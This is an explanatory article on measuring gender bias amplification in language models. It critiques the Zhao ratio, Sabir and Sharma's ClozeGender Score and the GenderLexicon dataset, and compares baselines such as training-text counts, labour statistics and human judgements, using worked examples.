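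The correction's target is the training ratio, not an equal split, so women would still make up about two thirds of the cooks in a fully corrected model's predictions. Whether that is the right target depends on the data and on what the model is for, and can't be determined from the formula.

The count of contexts outside the margin also shows that the typical change was much larger, in both directions, than the published average suggests. On the imSitu development photos, which gave the 0.050, 154 of the 212 verbs were outside the margin before the correction, but only 45.75%, or 97, were amplified. If both figures cover the same verbs, at least 57 must have moved by more than 0.05 in the opposite direction. The 97 amplified verbs must then have risen by an average of about 0.14 or more for the mean to be 0.050.

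### The same calculation on text

Zhao and colleagues expected their approach to work for other language-processing tasks, and they suggested applying the correction to pronoun resolution next. Their paper won the best long paper award at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, so language researchers probably knew the formula even though it came from work on photos.

To use it on text, a tester replaces the activity with an occupation and the person in the photo with a pronoun. The baseline ratio b\* comes from co-occurrence counts in a body of text (a corpus), and the model's pronoun share takes the place of b̃. Here is an invented example with three occupations:

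| Occupation | Pronoun favoured in the corpus | Ratio in the corpus (b\*) | Ratio in the model (b̃) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | she | 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.06 |
| engineer | he | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| clerk | she | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The changes add up to 0.01, so the mean amplification is 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 0.003. The model exaggerates the stereotype for nurses and engineers, but the 15-point change for clerks has the opposite sign and nearly cancels those increases. Someone who saw only the mean would therefore think the model reproduces the corpus almost perfectly. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), which proposes a later version of the score, avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the changes. For these three occupations, that average would be about 0.10.

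The occupations also rank differently by ratio than by change. The model's output is most one-sided for nurses, at 0.96, but the amplification is greater for engineers.

For "clerk", the corpus slightly favours "she" (55%), while the model favours "he" (60%), so the model has a stronger preference than the corpus, but for the other pronoun. The formula tracks only the pronoun that the corpus favoured, so it counts this as a reduction in bias. For contexts close to the cutoff, the sign of the change is weak evidence of whether the model has become fairer, so it helps to check which contexts have crossed 0.5 before averaging.

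*How far can bias go?* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for an earlier OLMo model. For each occupation, it subtracts the female share in the training text from the female share in documents that the model wrote, and averages the differences. As written, its formula does not test which way an occupation leans, so it uses the female share even for occupations that the corpus associates with men. Applied to the example, it gives +0.06 for nurses, −0.10 for engineers (the share of "she" falls from 0.20 to 0.10) and −0.15 for clerks, an average of −0.06. That would count as "de-amplification", although the model exaggerates two of the three stereotypes. The average measures a change in skew, which is whether the model writes about women more or less often than its corpus does, and this can have the opposite sign to a change in stereotyping.

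Stańczak and Augenstein also note that the formula works on individual words, so it would need to be extended to serve as a general measure of bias. It can compare "nurse" in a corpus with "nurse" in a model's output, but it cannot measure a stereotype that takes a whole sentence to express.

### Where the word "correction" comes from

Sabir and Sharma introduce the formula by saying that Zhao and colleagues' work "interprets gender bias towards a particular gender as a correction". The formula that follows is b(o,g), the plain share, with no baseline and no subtraction. Despite the word "correction", the ratio doesn't adjust a biased number, for example by dividing out the general frequency of men and women.

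The original paper uses the word "correlation" rather than "correction". Its stated goal is to "identify the correlations that are potentially amplified by a learned model", and it describes a context as "positively correlated" with a gender when the ratio passes the cutoff. In their 2021 survey, Stańczak and Augenstein write that Zhao and colleagues "interpret gender bias as correlations that are potentially amplified by the model". *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) repeats that sentence word for word.

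Sabir and Sharma's sentence has the same structure as the survey's, including the verb "interpret", which the 2017 paper doesn't use when it defines the ratio. The main difference is that Sabir and Sharma write "a correction" where the survey has "correlations". This is most likely a slip between two similar-looking words, made while paraphrasing the survey or by an automatic spelling tool. That is an inference, because Sabir and Sharma don't cite the survey and may have arrived at a similar sentence on their own.

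Their other writing is consistent with "correction" being a slip. They begin the abstract of the same paper by saying that they investigate "the correlation between gender and contextual biases". Two years earlier, in *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró (2023) used the same formula to study image captions and called it the "gender bias ratio", which is a better name. In captions from seven models, men's share of the gendered mentions that went with skateboards ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Those numbers alone show a very strong lean toward men, but not amplification.

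Neither of the two possible defenses of the word "correction" is convincing. Sabir and Sharma may have been thinking of the constraint procedure, which is a correction, but they don't use that procedure or mention its constraints. Or they may have meant their own method, which revises a language model's probability for a pronoun according to how closely the pronoun is related to a context word. That revision could reasonably be called a correction, but it is their invention, so they couldn't attribute it to Zhao and colleagues.

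"Correlation" is a loose term for the ratio. In statistics, two things are positively correlated if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. The Zhao ratio has the same cutoff of 0.5 for every context, regardless of those frequencies. In a corpus where 70% of all gendered words are male, an occupation with a male ratio of 0.60 therefore counts as leaning towards men, even though it appears with men less often than the average word does.

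## How have Sabir and Sharma applied the ratio to pronoun completion?

In July 2025, Sabir and Sharma introduced the ClozeGender Score, which adjusts a pronoun's probability according to how closely the pronoun is related to one chosen word in the sentence, then uses the adjusted probability in the Zhao ratio. They tested it mainly on sentences that end in a pronoun, such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him". Most of the open models they tried favoured "him" in about half of the sentences. These results are useful data on pronoun shares, but they are not evidence of amplification, because Sabir and Sharma had no baseline from the training text.

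### The ClozeGender Score

The score for a pronoun g and a context word c is

score(g) = P(g | the words before it)^(1 − sim(g, c))

P is the probability that the language model assigns to the pronoun at the end of the sentence. The similarity, sim, comes from a static word embedding, a separate table that gives each word a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar lists, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the words are unrelated.

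Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger. If "her" has a probability of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.40 to "recipe", its score is 0.01^0.6, or about 0.063. A similarity of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, and a similarity of 1 turns any probability into 1.

Sabir and Sharma applied the adjustment to the chef sentence, for which GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, had a male share of 47%. The share fell to 38% with the noun "recipe" as the context word and to 44% with the verb "crafted". In the "Someone" version, it fell from 35% to 27% with the noun and to 33% with the verb.

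They made the adjustment because a plain probability reflects the whole sentence, in which they expect the occupation to have the most influence. They wanted a score more sensitive to whichever word they were studying.

### The 2023 forerunner

The exponent comes from a psychological model by Sergey Blok, Douglas Medin and Daniel Osherson of how people revise a probability when they learn something related. The closer the relation, the larger the revision. If the new information was already likely, it changes the estimate less. Sabir and Padró used this model in 2023 for their Gender Score, which measures bias in image captions:

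score = P(caption)^α, where α = [(1 − sim) ÷ (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(object))

For the caption "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain", GPT-2 computes P(caption), the average probability of the caption's words, without access to the image. An image classifier detects the umbrella with confidence P(object), and a third model measures the similarity between the caption and "umbrella". If the caption's probability is 0.10, the similarity 0.40 and the classifier's confidence 0.30, then α is 0.55 and the score is 0.28. If the confidence were 1, α would be 1 and the score would stay at 0.10. The tester repeats this with "man" in the caption and compares the two scores.

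The 2025 version drops the classifier's confidence and shortens the exponent to 1 − sim. More importantly, the umbrella was new information because GPT-2 had no access to the image, but in the chef sentence, GPT-2 has already processed "recipe" and "crafted" when it predicts the pronoun. The adjustment therefore counts one of these words twice.

Sabir and Sharma acknowledge that their score depends on the quality of the embeddings, but they don't consider this a flaw because likelihood revision requires information from outside the model. The embedding comes from outside GPT-2 but the word doesn't, so the final score mixes GPT-2's gender associations with the embedding's, and a reader can't separate them using that score alone.

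### How much the embedding can change the result

A few invented cases show how the exponent affects the male share:

| P(him) | P(her) | Similarity of "him" | Similarity of "her" | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | no adjustment | no adjustment | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.619 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.506 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.563 |

In the second row, the share moves towards an even split even though the context word is equally close to both pronouns. If both similarities were 0.90, the share would be 0.517. A high similarity raises each pronoun's score but shrinks the ratio between the two scores, although Sabir and Sharma describe high similarity as amplifying the bias.

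In the third row, a difference of 0.10 between the two similarities almost cancels a two-to-one preference for "him". Smaller differences also affect the share. A bicycle is not a strongly gendered object, but in GloVe, a widely used embedding, Sabir and Padró got similarities to "bicycle" of 0.31 for "man" and 0.27 for "woman". A gap of that size in favour of "her" would lower the share in the second row from 0.619 to about 0.575.

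The fourth row has the same two-to-one preference and the same similarities as the third, but both pronouns are ten times as probable. This might happen because fewer other words fit at the end of the sentence. The male share is now 0.563 instead of 0.506, so the score depends partly on how much probability goes to words like "the" and "a". Writing the score as log odds shows why:

ln(odds of "him") = (1 − sim_him) × ln[P(him) ÷ P(her)] + (sim_her − sim_him) × ln P(her)

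The last term multiplies the gap in similarity by the logarithm of P(her), which is −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and −2.3 when it is 0.10. The embedding therefore has more influence when the pronouns are improbable. Two models with identical pronoun shares can get different scores just because one gives pronouns less probability overall. Converting the probabilities to shares before applying the exponent would fix this, and the last two rows would then both give 0.593.

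### The GenderLexicon sentences

For their main test, Sabir and Sharma built a dataset called GenderLexicon. It has 837 unique sentences, each with "him", "her" and "them", which makes 2,511 in all. "Them" plays no part in the male and female shares. ChatGPT wrote the sentences from a single example, following this pattern:

The [occupation] mentioned that the [noun] was [verb] by [pronoun].

Three people corrected the results (for instance, ChatGPT had written "exposé" for "expose") and marked the occupation, noun and verb in each sentence. Sabir and Sharma needed people because ChatGPT and GPT-4 struggled with this.

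GenderLexicon sentences mention only one person, so a model doesn't have to choose between two people as it does in WinoBias and Winogender. But "him" in the chef sentence could still refer to someone else. A chef who meant himself would more naturally say that he had crafted the recipe, so a model that prefers "her" here isn't necessarily treating the chef as a woman. "Her" also has an advantage in this position because it can be either an object or a possessive pronoun.

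A second version of the dataset replaces every occupation with "someone". Sabir and Sharma consider occupation the main source of gender bias, so removing it lets them study the nouns and verbs separately.

They also had people choose the pronouns. Without instructions, the participants chose male pronouns 80.74% of the time. Sabir and Sharma then told them to look up unfamiliar occupations, such as astronomer, in sources like labour statistics. The male share fell by about 20 points for two of the three participants. Sabir and Sharma conclude that people tend to assume a worker is a man when they don't know the occupation.

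That is plausible, but the instruction also changed the task. Someone who consults labour statistics reports who does the job, which may differ from the stereotype. The "human" figure in the results tables is a male share of 0.54, apparently from a professional annotator. It isn't a very reliable standard, since Sabir and colleagues later reported only moderate agreement between annotators on these sentences (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

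### What the male shares mean

These are the male shares before any adjustment with embeddings:

| | Male share |
|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.51 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.63 |
| BERT | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 XL, with "someone" | 0.40 |

(The main results table also has a second row for GPT-2 XL, with a share of 0.56, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

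The Zhao ratio is calculated from counts, but a language model produces probabilities. Sabir and Sharma define the count as the "occurrences" of a context with each pronoun, without explaining how a probability becomes an occurrence. They may have added up the scores or counted the sentences in which "him" scored higher than "her".

The choice can change the result a great deal, as the 2023 work on captions shows. For one captioning model, Sabir and Padró got a male share of 0.50 from the average scores. In a related test, they hid the gender in the captions and counted how often each gender scored higher. "Man" scored higher 616 times and "woman" 217 times, a male share of about 0.74.

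The 2025 results seem to count how often each option scored higher, rather than average the scores. The best evidence is a test of racial bias in which Sabir and Sharma kept "them" as the pronoun and measured the similarity between the occupation and words such as "white" and "black". With an embedding called fastText, "white" had a share of 0.99, and they remark that dancer was the only occupation associated with "black". A count would produce 0.99 if "white" were even slightly closer to nearly every occupation, whereas an average would produce it only if the similarities were very far apart.

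In that test, the embedding alone determines which group scores higher, because the sentence is the same for both groups and so the language model gives "them" the same probability. When Sabir and Sharma kept GPT-2 XL but switched to a version of GloVe designed to be gender-neutral, the share for "white" fell from 0.99 to 0.28.

If the male shares in the table are also counts of winners, a value near 0.50 is compatible with complete stereotyping, as with the invented model that always chose "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers. The human annotator marked the stereotypical pronoun for every sentence, and the male share was still only 0.54. A figure like this mainly reflects which occupations ChatGPT included. The GloVe-adjusted score of 0.51 or 0.52 therefore does not necessarily show less bias than the human annotation, although Sabir and Sharma suggest that it does.

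A share far from 0.54 is more informative. ChatGPT favoured male pronouns in 80% of sentences, so at least 26% of all sentences had a female human label but a male pronoun from ChatGPT. That is more than half of the sentences with a female label, which indicates a strong skew.

Sabir and Sharma describe their results as a "bias amplification ratio", but the tables contain only shares, with no baseline. The fall from 47% to 38% in the chef sentence doesn't measure amplification by the model either, since the embedding caused it.

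Sabir and Sharma also write that bias decreases in Llama 3.1 8B and is amplified as the model gets larger. But the 70B model's share is 0.51, slightly closer to an even split than the 8B model's 0.48. The difference is about 25 of the 837 sentences, and each share has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it may well be due to chance. They attribute the smaller model's result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training based on people's ratings. But in their follow-up study, Sabir and colleagues list the base versions of Llama 3.1, which have not had that training. If Sabir and Sharma used the same versions, the training can't explain their result.

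The result for DeepSeek-R1 8B is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama 3.1 8B on the output of a much larger model. The resulting model's male share is 15 points higher than Llama's, a difference of about 125 sentences. In the follow-up, it agreed with the human labels slightly less often than Llama did (69% against 73%). This training therefore seems to have increased the model's skew towards "him" without making it more stereotyped.

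### Nouns, verbs and occupations

From the adjusted scores, Sabir and Sharma conclude that nouns lean towards women and verbs towards men. These are the male shares for GPT-2 XL on GenderLexicon, where the unadjusted share was 0.51:

| Embedding | Noun | Verb | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| fastText | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
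| DD-GloVe | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

GN-GloVe and DD-GloVe are versions of GloVe altered to reduce gender bias. The noun result holds for all five embeddings, though its size varies a lot. The verb result holds for only three, and with fastText it is one point above an even split.

Verbs had a much clearer effect on WinoBias and Winogender. Sabir and Sharma used the sentences in which they could link a verb and an occupation directly to the pronoun, and made the other person in each sentence neutral. On WinoBias, the male share rose from 0.77 before the adjustment to between 0.81 and 0.93 with the verb as the context word, but fell to between 0.54 and 0.70 with the occupation. On Winogender, verbs raised the share from 0.76 to between 0.89 and 0.98.

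This doesn't necessarily mean that the verbs are stereotypically male. Sabir and Sharma also measured how strongly the words were associated with gender in each embedding, and verbs had weaker associations than occupations in all of them, on both datasets. It seems odd that the less gendered words had the more consistent effect. A possible explanation is that "him" is slightly closer than "her" to verbs in general, which would consistently favour "him" even when the verb had nothing to do with men. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen verbs would test this.

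A tiny difference in similarity could be enough to change which pronoun scores higher on these two datasets. Because the pronoun can appear anywhere in the sentence, Sabir and Sharma used the average probability of all the words instead of the pronoun's probability. Most of those words are the same in both versions. Suppose the averages are 0.200 with "him" and 0.195 with "her", and "him" has a similarity of 0.30 to the context word. "Her" will score higher if its similarity is above 0.311.

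A tester can measure a word's influence without an embedding by changing the word and measuring how much the model's pronoun probabilities shift. Chen and colleagues did this for 124 gendered concepts. They paired each prompt with a control, for example "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone shopped at some store". They used GloVe only to check their labels for the concepts, so it doesn't affect the measured shift.

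The "someone" sentences in GenderLexicon allow the same comparison for occupations. For GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, Sabir and Sharma report a male share of 0.53 with the occupations and 0.41 with "someone", which suggests that occupations make the model more likely to choose "him". But when they used "person" instead, the share was 0.65, which suggests the opposite. Neither word is neutral for the model, so it makes sense to report results for both.

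### Scoring the last word or every word

Sabir and Sharma put the pronoun at the end so that a causal model can use the whole sentence to predict it. They compared this with averaging the probabilities of all the words except the first. These are some of the rates at which each method agreed with the human labels:

| | Last word | Every word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 XL adjusted with GloVe | 0.73 | 0.70 |
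| GPT-J | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-J adjusted with GloVe | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-J, with "someone" | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-J, with "person" | 0.58 | 0.62 |

They write that last-word scoring reflects human bias better for all models, but plain GPT-J is an exception. In the sentences with "someone" or "person", scoring every word gave better agreement in six of ten comparisons. Last-word scoring is clearly better for GPT-2 XL, and for most of the adjusted scores when the sentence includes an occupation.

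The two methods differ even for an unadjusted model, with GPT-2 XL's male share rising from 0.51 to 0.82 when every word counts. This is surprising because the words before the pronoun are identical in both versions of a sentence, so the difference probably comes from something after it. The obvious candidate is the full stop, which is more likely after "by him" than after "by her". This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's male share in the "someone" sentences falls slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39.

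Whatever the cause, changing the scoring method moved GPT-2 XL's male share by 31 points on the same sentences. Its shares of 0.77 on WinoBias and 0.76 on Winogender come from whole-sentence averages, so they aren't comparable with its 0.51 on GenderLexicon.

The agreement rates also test the embedding adjustment. For GPT-2 XL with last-word scoring, the adjustment raised agreement from 71% to between 72% and 73%. Two percentage points are about 17 sentences, so the gain is small. For GPT-J, the gain was larger when the sentence had no occupation. With GloVe, agreement rose from 60% to 66% for "someone" and from 58% to 67% for "person". In these cases, the adjustment apparently used the occupation that Sabir and Sharma had removed from the sentence. The embedding seems to contain information about stereotypes, but it adds little when the sentence already names the occupation.

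Sabir and Sharma acknowledge that applying the score to other datasets takes human work, because someone has to identify the context words and some sentences don't contain a suitable one. For CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped statements, they had GPT-4 suggest a concept for each sentence and then corrected its suggestions by hand. For "Women are bad at learning", the concept was "ineptitude". They took a similar approach in a Japanese test, using the stereotype behind each sentence as its context. GPT-2 XL's male share on CrowS-Pairs was 0.42 before the adjustment and between 0.42 and 0.57 after it, depending on the embedding. The choice of embedding alone could therefore put the model's share below or above the human figure of 0.53.

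## What should the model's pronoun ratio be compared with?

Researchers compare a model's pronoun ratio with four main baselines: its training text, an equal split, labour statistics and human judgements. The same output can count as amplification against one baseline and as the opposite against another. Suppose that a model gives "she" a share of 80% in sentences about some occupation (all the numbers here are invented):

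| Baseline | Question | Baseline share of "she" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Did the model exaggerate its data? | 70% | +10 points |
| Equal split | Does it treat the genders alike? | 50% | +30 points |
| Labour statistics | Does it match the workforce? | 88% | −8 points |
| Human judgement | Does it share people's expectations? | 80% | 0 |

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Only the first measures bias amplification as Zhao and colleagues defined it. A comparison with an equal split measures how one-sided the model is, whatever the cause. The original formula can't be used for that comparison because it averages only over contexts with a baseline ratio above 0.5, and an equal split sets every baseline to exactly 0.5.

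The training text is also the hardest baseline to get. Someone has to find the text, search it and decide what to count.

### Counting a ratio in a text

The tester has to choose which words count as gendered, how close they must be to the occupation, and what to do with texts that mention both men and women. Here is an invented passage:

"The nurse checked the chart. She called the doctor, and he came at once. The nurse thanked him."

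The female share for each occupation depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | Nurse | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Count gendered words in the same sentence | 0% (0 of 1) | 50% (1 of 2) |
| Count gendered words anywhere in the passage | 33% (1 of 3) | 33% (1 of 3) |
| Discard passages that mention both genders | no result | no result |
| Count only words that refer to the worker | 100% (1 of 1) | 0% (0 of 2) |

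The sentence rule makes the nurse look male because the only gendered word in a sentence with "nurse" is "him", which refers to the doctor. A wider window includes the "She" in the second sentence, but also the doctor's pronouns.

*How far can bias go?* used the sentence rule for its corpus but classified each generated text as a whole and discarded those that mentioned both genders. The invented passage would therefore count if it were in the corpus but not if the model had written it. Using different rules could cause part of any difference between the two ratios, so it is safer to use one rule for both.

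The ratio in the training text also depends on which gendered words are counted. For the later training text of OLMo 3, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* counted pronouns, family words such as "aunt", and titles, but not compounds such as "fireman". Some of these words, such as "miss" and "pop", have other meanings, and "lord" and "king" probably add many male words from religious and historical texts. Counting only pronouns would more closely match a test that compares "he" with "she".

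The same study shows why a count for the whole corpus can't replace a count for each occupation. Female words were slightly more common overall, but most occupations leaned male when the researchers used a classifier to label the gender of the person with each occupation. The two results may also describe different text, because the researchers ran the classifier only on the users' side of the conversations. In this kind of training, a model usually learns to write the other side.

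### "She went to see the doctor"

Wang and Russakovsky use this sentence to illustrate the main error in co-occurrence counts. The sentence adds to the count for female doctors, although "she" refers to the patient and the doctor's gender is unknown.

Errors of this kind can create the appearance of amplification. Let r be the fraction of the counted words that really refer to the worker, t the female share among those words, and g the female share among the rest:

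counted ratio = r × t + (1 − r) × g

Suppose that 90% of the gendered words that refer to nurses are female, but half of the counted words refer to other people, and 40% of those words are female. The counted ratio is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. If the model gives "she" a share of 0.80, it seems to have amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points, when it has actually reduced the imbalance by 10 points from the true ratio of 0.90.

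A larger corpus doesn't help, because the same error occurs throughout. The value of g also varies between occupations, since the other people mentioned near a nurse may be doctors and those mentioned near a teacher may be children.

Programs that resolve references could remove the error, but they have gender biases of their own, as the WinoBias results showed. A program that links "she" to "nurse" more readily than it links "he" would raise the baseline for nurses and could hide real amplification. The classifier in the OLMo 3 study may have the same problem. It used up to 480 tokens around each mention to label the worker as male, female or neither. "Neither" is the correct label for the doctor, but a classifier with strong stereotypes may label the doctor "male".

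A check that takes less work is to have people label a random sample of mentions. With 400 usable labels for an occupation, the margin of error for t is at most about 5 percentage points.

Another option is to count the exact words of the test sentence:

share of "she" = count("nurse said that she") ÷ [count("nurse said that she") + count("nurse said that he")]

In this phrase the pronoun usually refers to the nurse, and the count comes from the same context in which the model predicts a pronoun. The count therefore seems a better baseline for a causal model than general co-occurrence. But long phrases are rare, so some occupations may have only a handful of examples.

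### Searching the training text

Counting phrases in trillions of words is now quick. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the places where "nurse said that she" begins are next to each other in the list, so a program only has to find the first and last to calculate the count. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, each count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

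According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, the public service covers the Pile (about 383 billion tokens), a version of Dolma (2.6 trillion) and the training data of several OLMo 2 models (about 4.6 trillion each). *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index 7% of the size of a standard suffix array index. Its developers used it to make 46 terabytes of internet text searchable.

It is harder to count two words that appear near each other. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often diagnoses appear with other medical concepts, describes several limits:

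- The two terms can be at most 1,000 tokens apart, which is a generous window for a pronoun and an occupation.
- If either term occurs more than 500,000 times, the result is an estimate. "He" and "she" pass that limit in any large corpus.
- Capital letters and leading spaces change the count, so the tester has to search for each version of a word.
- A search can combine at most four alternatives with "or", so a long list of gendered words needs several searches.

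Adding up those searches can count the same text twice. For example, the number of texts with "he" or "him" is the number with "he" plus the number with "him", minus the number with both.

The search tool in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts documents instead. A document with one "she" and fifty uses of "he" adds one to each pronoun's count, so long documents move the ratio towards an equal split. *How far can bias go?* avoided this by using the tool only to retrieve documents, 100,000 for each of 220 occupations, and then counting within sentences.

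Samples of that size leave very little random error, but how the documents are chosen can still distort the ratio. By default, many search engines rank documents by relevance, which favours those that repeat the search term, so the top results for "nurse" may include more job advertisements and fewer novels than a random sample would.

### When the training data are secret

Most companies don't publish their training data, so testers use a similar public corpus instead. How similar it is varies a lot. *What's In My Big Data?* matches corpora with the models trained on them. It lists OpenWebText for GPT-2 and notes that the original data are private. For GPT-J, it lists the Pile, the actual training corpus, so Sabir and Sharma could have calculated the training-text baseline they lacked for at least one of their models.

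Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, used the Pile as a stand-in for the training data of Llama 2, Mistral and other models. They argue that it is large and varied enough to be a reasonable approximation, and cite evidence that some behaviours carry over between models with shared training data. They used the Pile's word counts to find sentences without strongly gendered words, then checked how often each model gave the "he" and "she" versions similar probabilities (within a factor of 1.65).

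They expected models trained on the Pile to do better, since the counts came from those models' own data. But on their set of the shortest sentences, the ranges overlapped almost completely: 12% to 40% of pairs for models trained on the Pile, and 9% to 37% for Llama 2, MPT, OLMo and Mistral models. The Pile may represent the other models' data well, or the counts may have little effect on this test. Either would explain the overlap, so the results don't show that the Pile is a good stand-in for other models' data when measuring amplification.

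Calculating the score with several stand-in corpora would be more convincing. If a model has a more skewed pronoun ratio than the Pile, Dolma and RedPajama, its ratio is probably more skewed than that of its own training data too. If the score's sign changes from one corpus to another, the tester can't tell whether the model amplifies bias.

Chat models add another difficulty because they are trained first on general text and later on conversations and human preferences. Comparing the finished model's ratio with the ratio in the general text can show how much the two differ, but not which stage of training caused the difference.

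To study amplification itself, it is often better to test a model with open training data. The tester can then also change the data. In *Rewriting History*, researchers found documents that mentioned a profession for which the model was biased, replaced the stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones, and retrained the model. This directly tests whether the counted pairs of words influence the model's answers.

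### Labour statistics and human ratings

Labour statistics are easy to get, but their categories often don't match the words in a test. Wang and Russakovsky dropped eight of the 40 WinoBias occupations for this reason. "Attendant", for instance, could mean a flight attendant or a parking attendant. The OLMo 3 study matched "scientist" with a group that includes the social sciences, and "entrepreneur" with a leftover category of managers.

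The right comparison also depends on the country, the year and the purpose. The OLMo 3 study used US figures for 2025 and describes them as a reference point, not a target. Before its later training, the model's share of women was already higher than the workforce's in nearly all of 84 occupations. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), the character was a woman in more than 80% of the stories for 35 of 106 occupations, and a man in more than 80% for only five.

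Human ratings of occupations are on a different scale from a model's pronoun probabilities. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) converted ratings into probabilities, using a 2003 study in which people rated occupations from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male). But someone who rates a job 6 doesn't necessarily think that 83% of its workers are men. An error in the conversion would look like a difference between the model and people.

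Bas compared five OpenAI models with these ratings, with US labour statistics and with an equal split. All five came closest to the labour statistics. GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from an equal split was about four times its distance from the statistics.

By contrast, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested matched people's perceptions better than job statistics, and were more biased than either. The models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fitted the stereotype of a person's gender.

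The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Kotek and colleagues had models choose between occupations, while Bas asked models for the gender of a worker. Bas's ratings and statistics also covered different lists of jobs (404 and 316 entries), so the models may have come closer to the statistics partly because those jobs were easier to match.

Bas's measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, also can't detect amplification, because it measures how far the model is from the baseline but not in which direction. If the baseline is 70% men, a model at 90%, which exaggerates the imbalance, gets about the same score (roughly 0.115) as a model at 47%, which nearly removes it.

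### The same outputs against four baselines

Wang and Russakovsky tested how much the baseline matters by keeping a model's outputs fixed and changing only the comparison. They used FitBERT, a tool that fills blanks with BERT, and 20 templates of this form:

[He/She/They] [is/was] a [adjective] [occupation]

The templates combined two verb forms with ten adjectives common in Wikipedia, such as "new", "French" and "good". The researchers filled them with 32 occupations from WinoBias. They hid the pronoun and kept the occupation, then did the reverse, and scored the two directions separately with their own formula. They used the model's probabilities, not just its top prediction, because the blanks have no right answer.

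| Baseline | From occupation to pronoun | From pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, two pronouns | 0.137 | 0.008 |
| Equal split, three pronouns | 0.091 | 0.006 |
| Counts in English Wikipedia | 0.037 | −0.000 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 | −0.009 |

The first column ranges from clear amplification to a clear reduction, although the model's behavior was the same each time. The numbers in the second column are small partly because the probability is spread over many occupations, so the columns aren't comparable.

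The first and last rows can be converted to pronoun shares. With two pronouns and an equal split, the score is the average share of the stereotypical pronoun minus 0.5, so BERT gave that pronoun a share of about 64% on average. The majority gender in these occupations made up about 76% of the workforce on average. BERT therefore favoured the stereotypical pronoun, but gave it a smaller share than that gender's share of the workforce.

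For the equal split, the researchers had to decide which pronoun was stereotypical before scoring. They used WinoBias to choose it and set the baseline for that pronoun one ten-millionth above 0.5.

The drop from 0.137 to 0.091 probably has little to do with how BERT treats "they". In both columns, the second score is almost exactly two thirds of the first, as expected if the formula averages over three pronouns instead of two. These templates are also a poor test of "they" because they produce ungrammatical sentences such as "They is a good nurse".

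The Wikipedia result is the only one that compares BERT with text it learned from, and it is weak evidence of amplification. The score is 0.037 with a margin of 0.031, so it is barely above zero. Wikipedia was only part of BERT's training text, which also included a large collection of books. The count used simple co-occurrence, so it included errors like the doctor sentence. Wang and Russakovsky say they meant it as a demonstration, not a rigorous measurement.

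They also warn that the negative score does not show that BERT is fair. BERT favoured "he" overall, which increased the imbalance in some male-dominated occupations and reduced it in female-dominated ones. These changes partly cancelled out in the average.

They conclude that sentence completion has no ground truth, so the choice of baseline is a value judgement that depends on what the model is for and where people use it.

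This argument is convincing about how a model ought to behave. As Bas also points out, a tester who wants equal treatment and one who wants statistical realism will disagree about the same output. No measurement can settle that disagreement. But the argument applies less to whether a model exaggerated its training text, because that text has some ratio of female to male nurses, whatever anyone thinks the ratio should be. Finding that ratio is mostly a matter of counting, though the tester still has to decide what to count.

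### Calibration against human stereotypes

Sabir and colleagues also used human judgement as the baseline, but they tested whether a model's confidence in a pronoun matches how often people consider that pronoun the stereotypical one. Their main dataset, GenderLex, consists of the GenderLexicon sentences with "him" and "her".

Their measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the sentences into bins by the model's confidence in its preferred pronoun, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the rate at which the choices agree with the human labels:

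ECE = sum over bins of (sentences in the bin ÷ all sentences) × |agreement rate − average confidence|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 sentences and agrees with the labels in 70 of them. In another 100 sentences, it is 60% confident and agrees in 60. The gaps between confidence and agreement are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

These are the results for six open models on GenderLex:

| Model | ECE | Gender-ECE | Agreement with labels |
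|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.076 | 0.076 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.085 | 0.090 | 68.6% |
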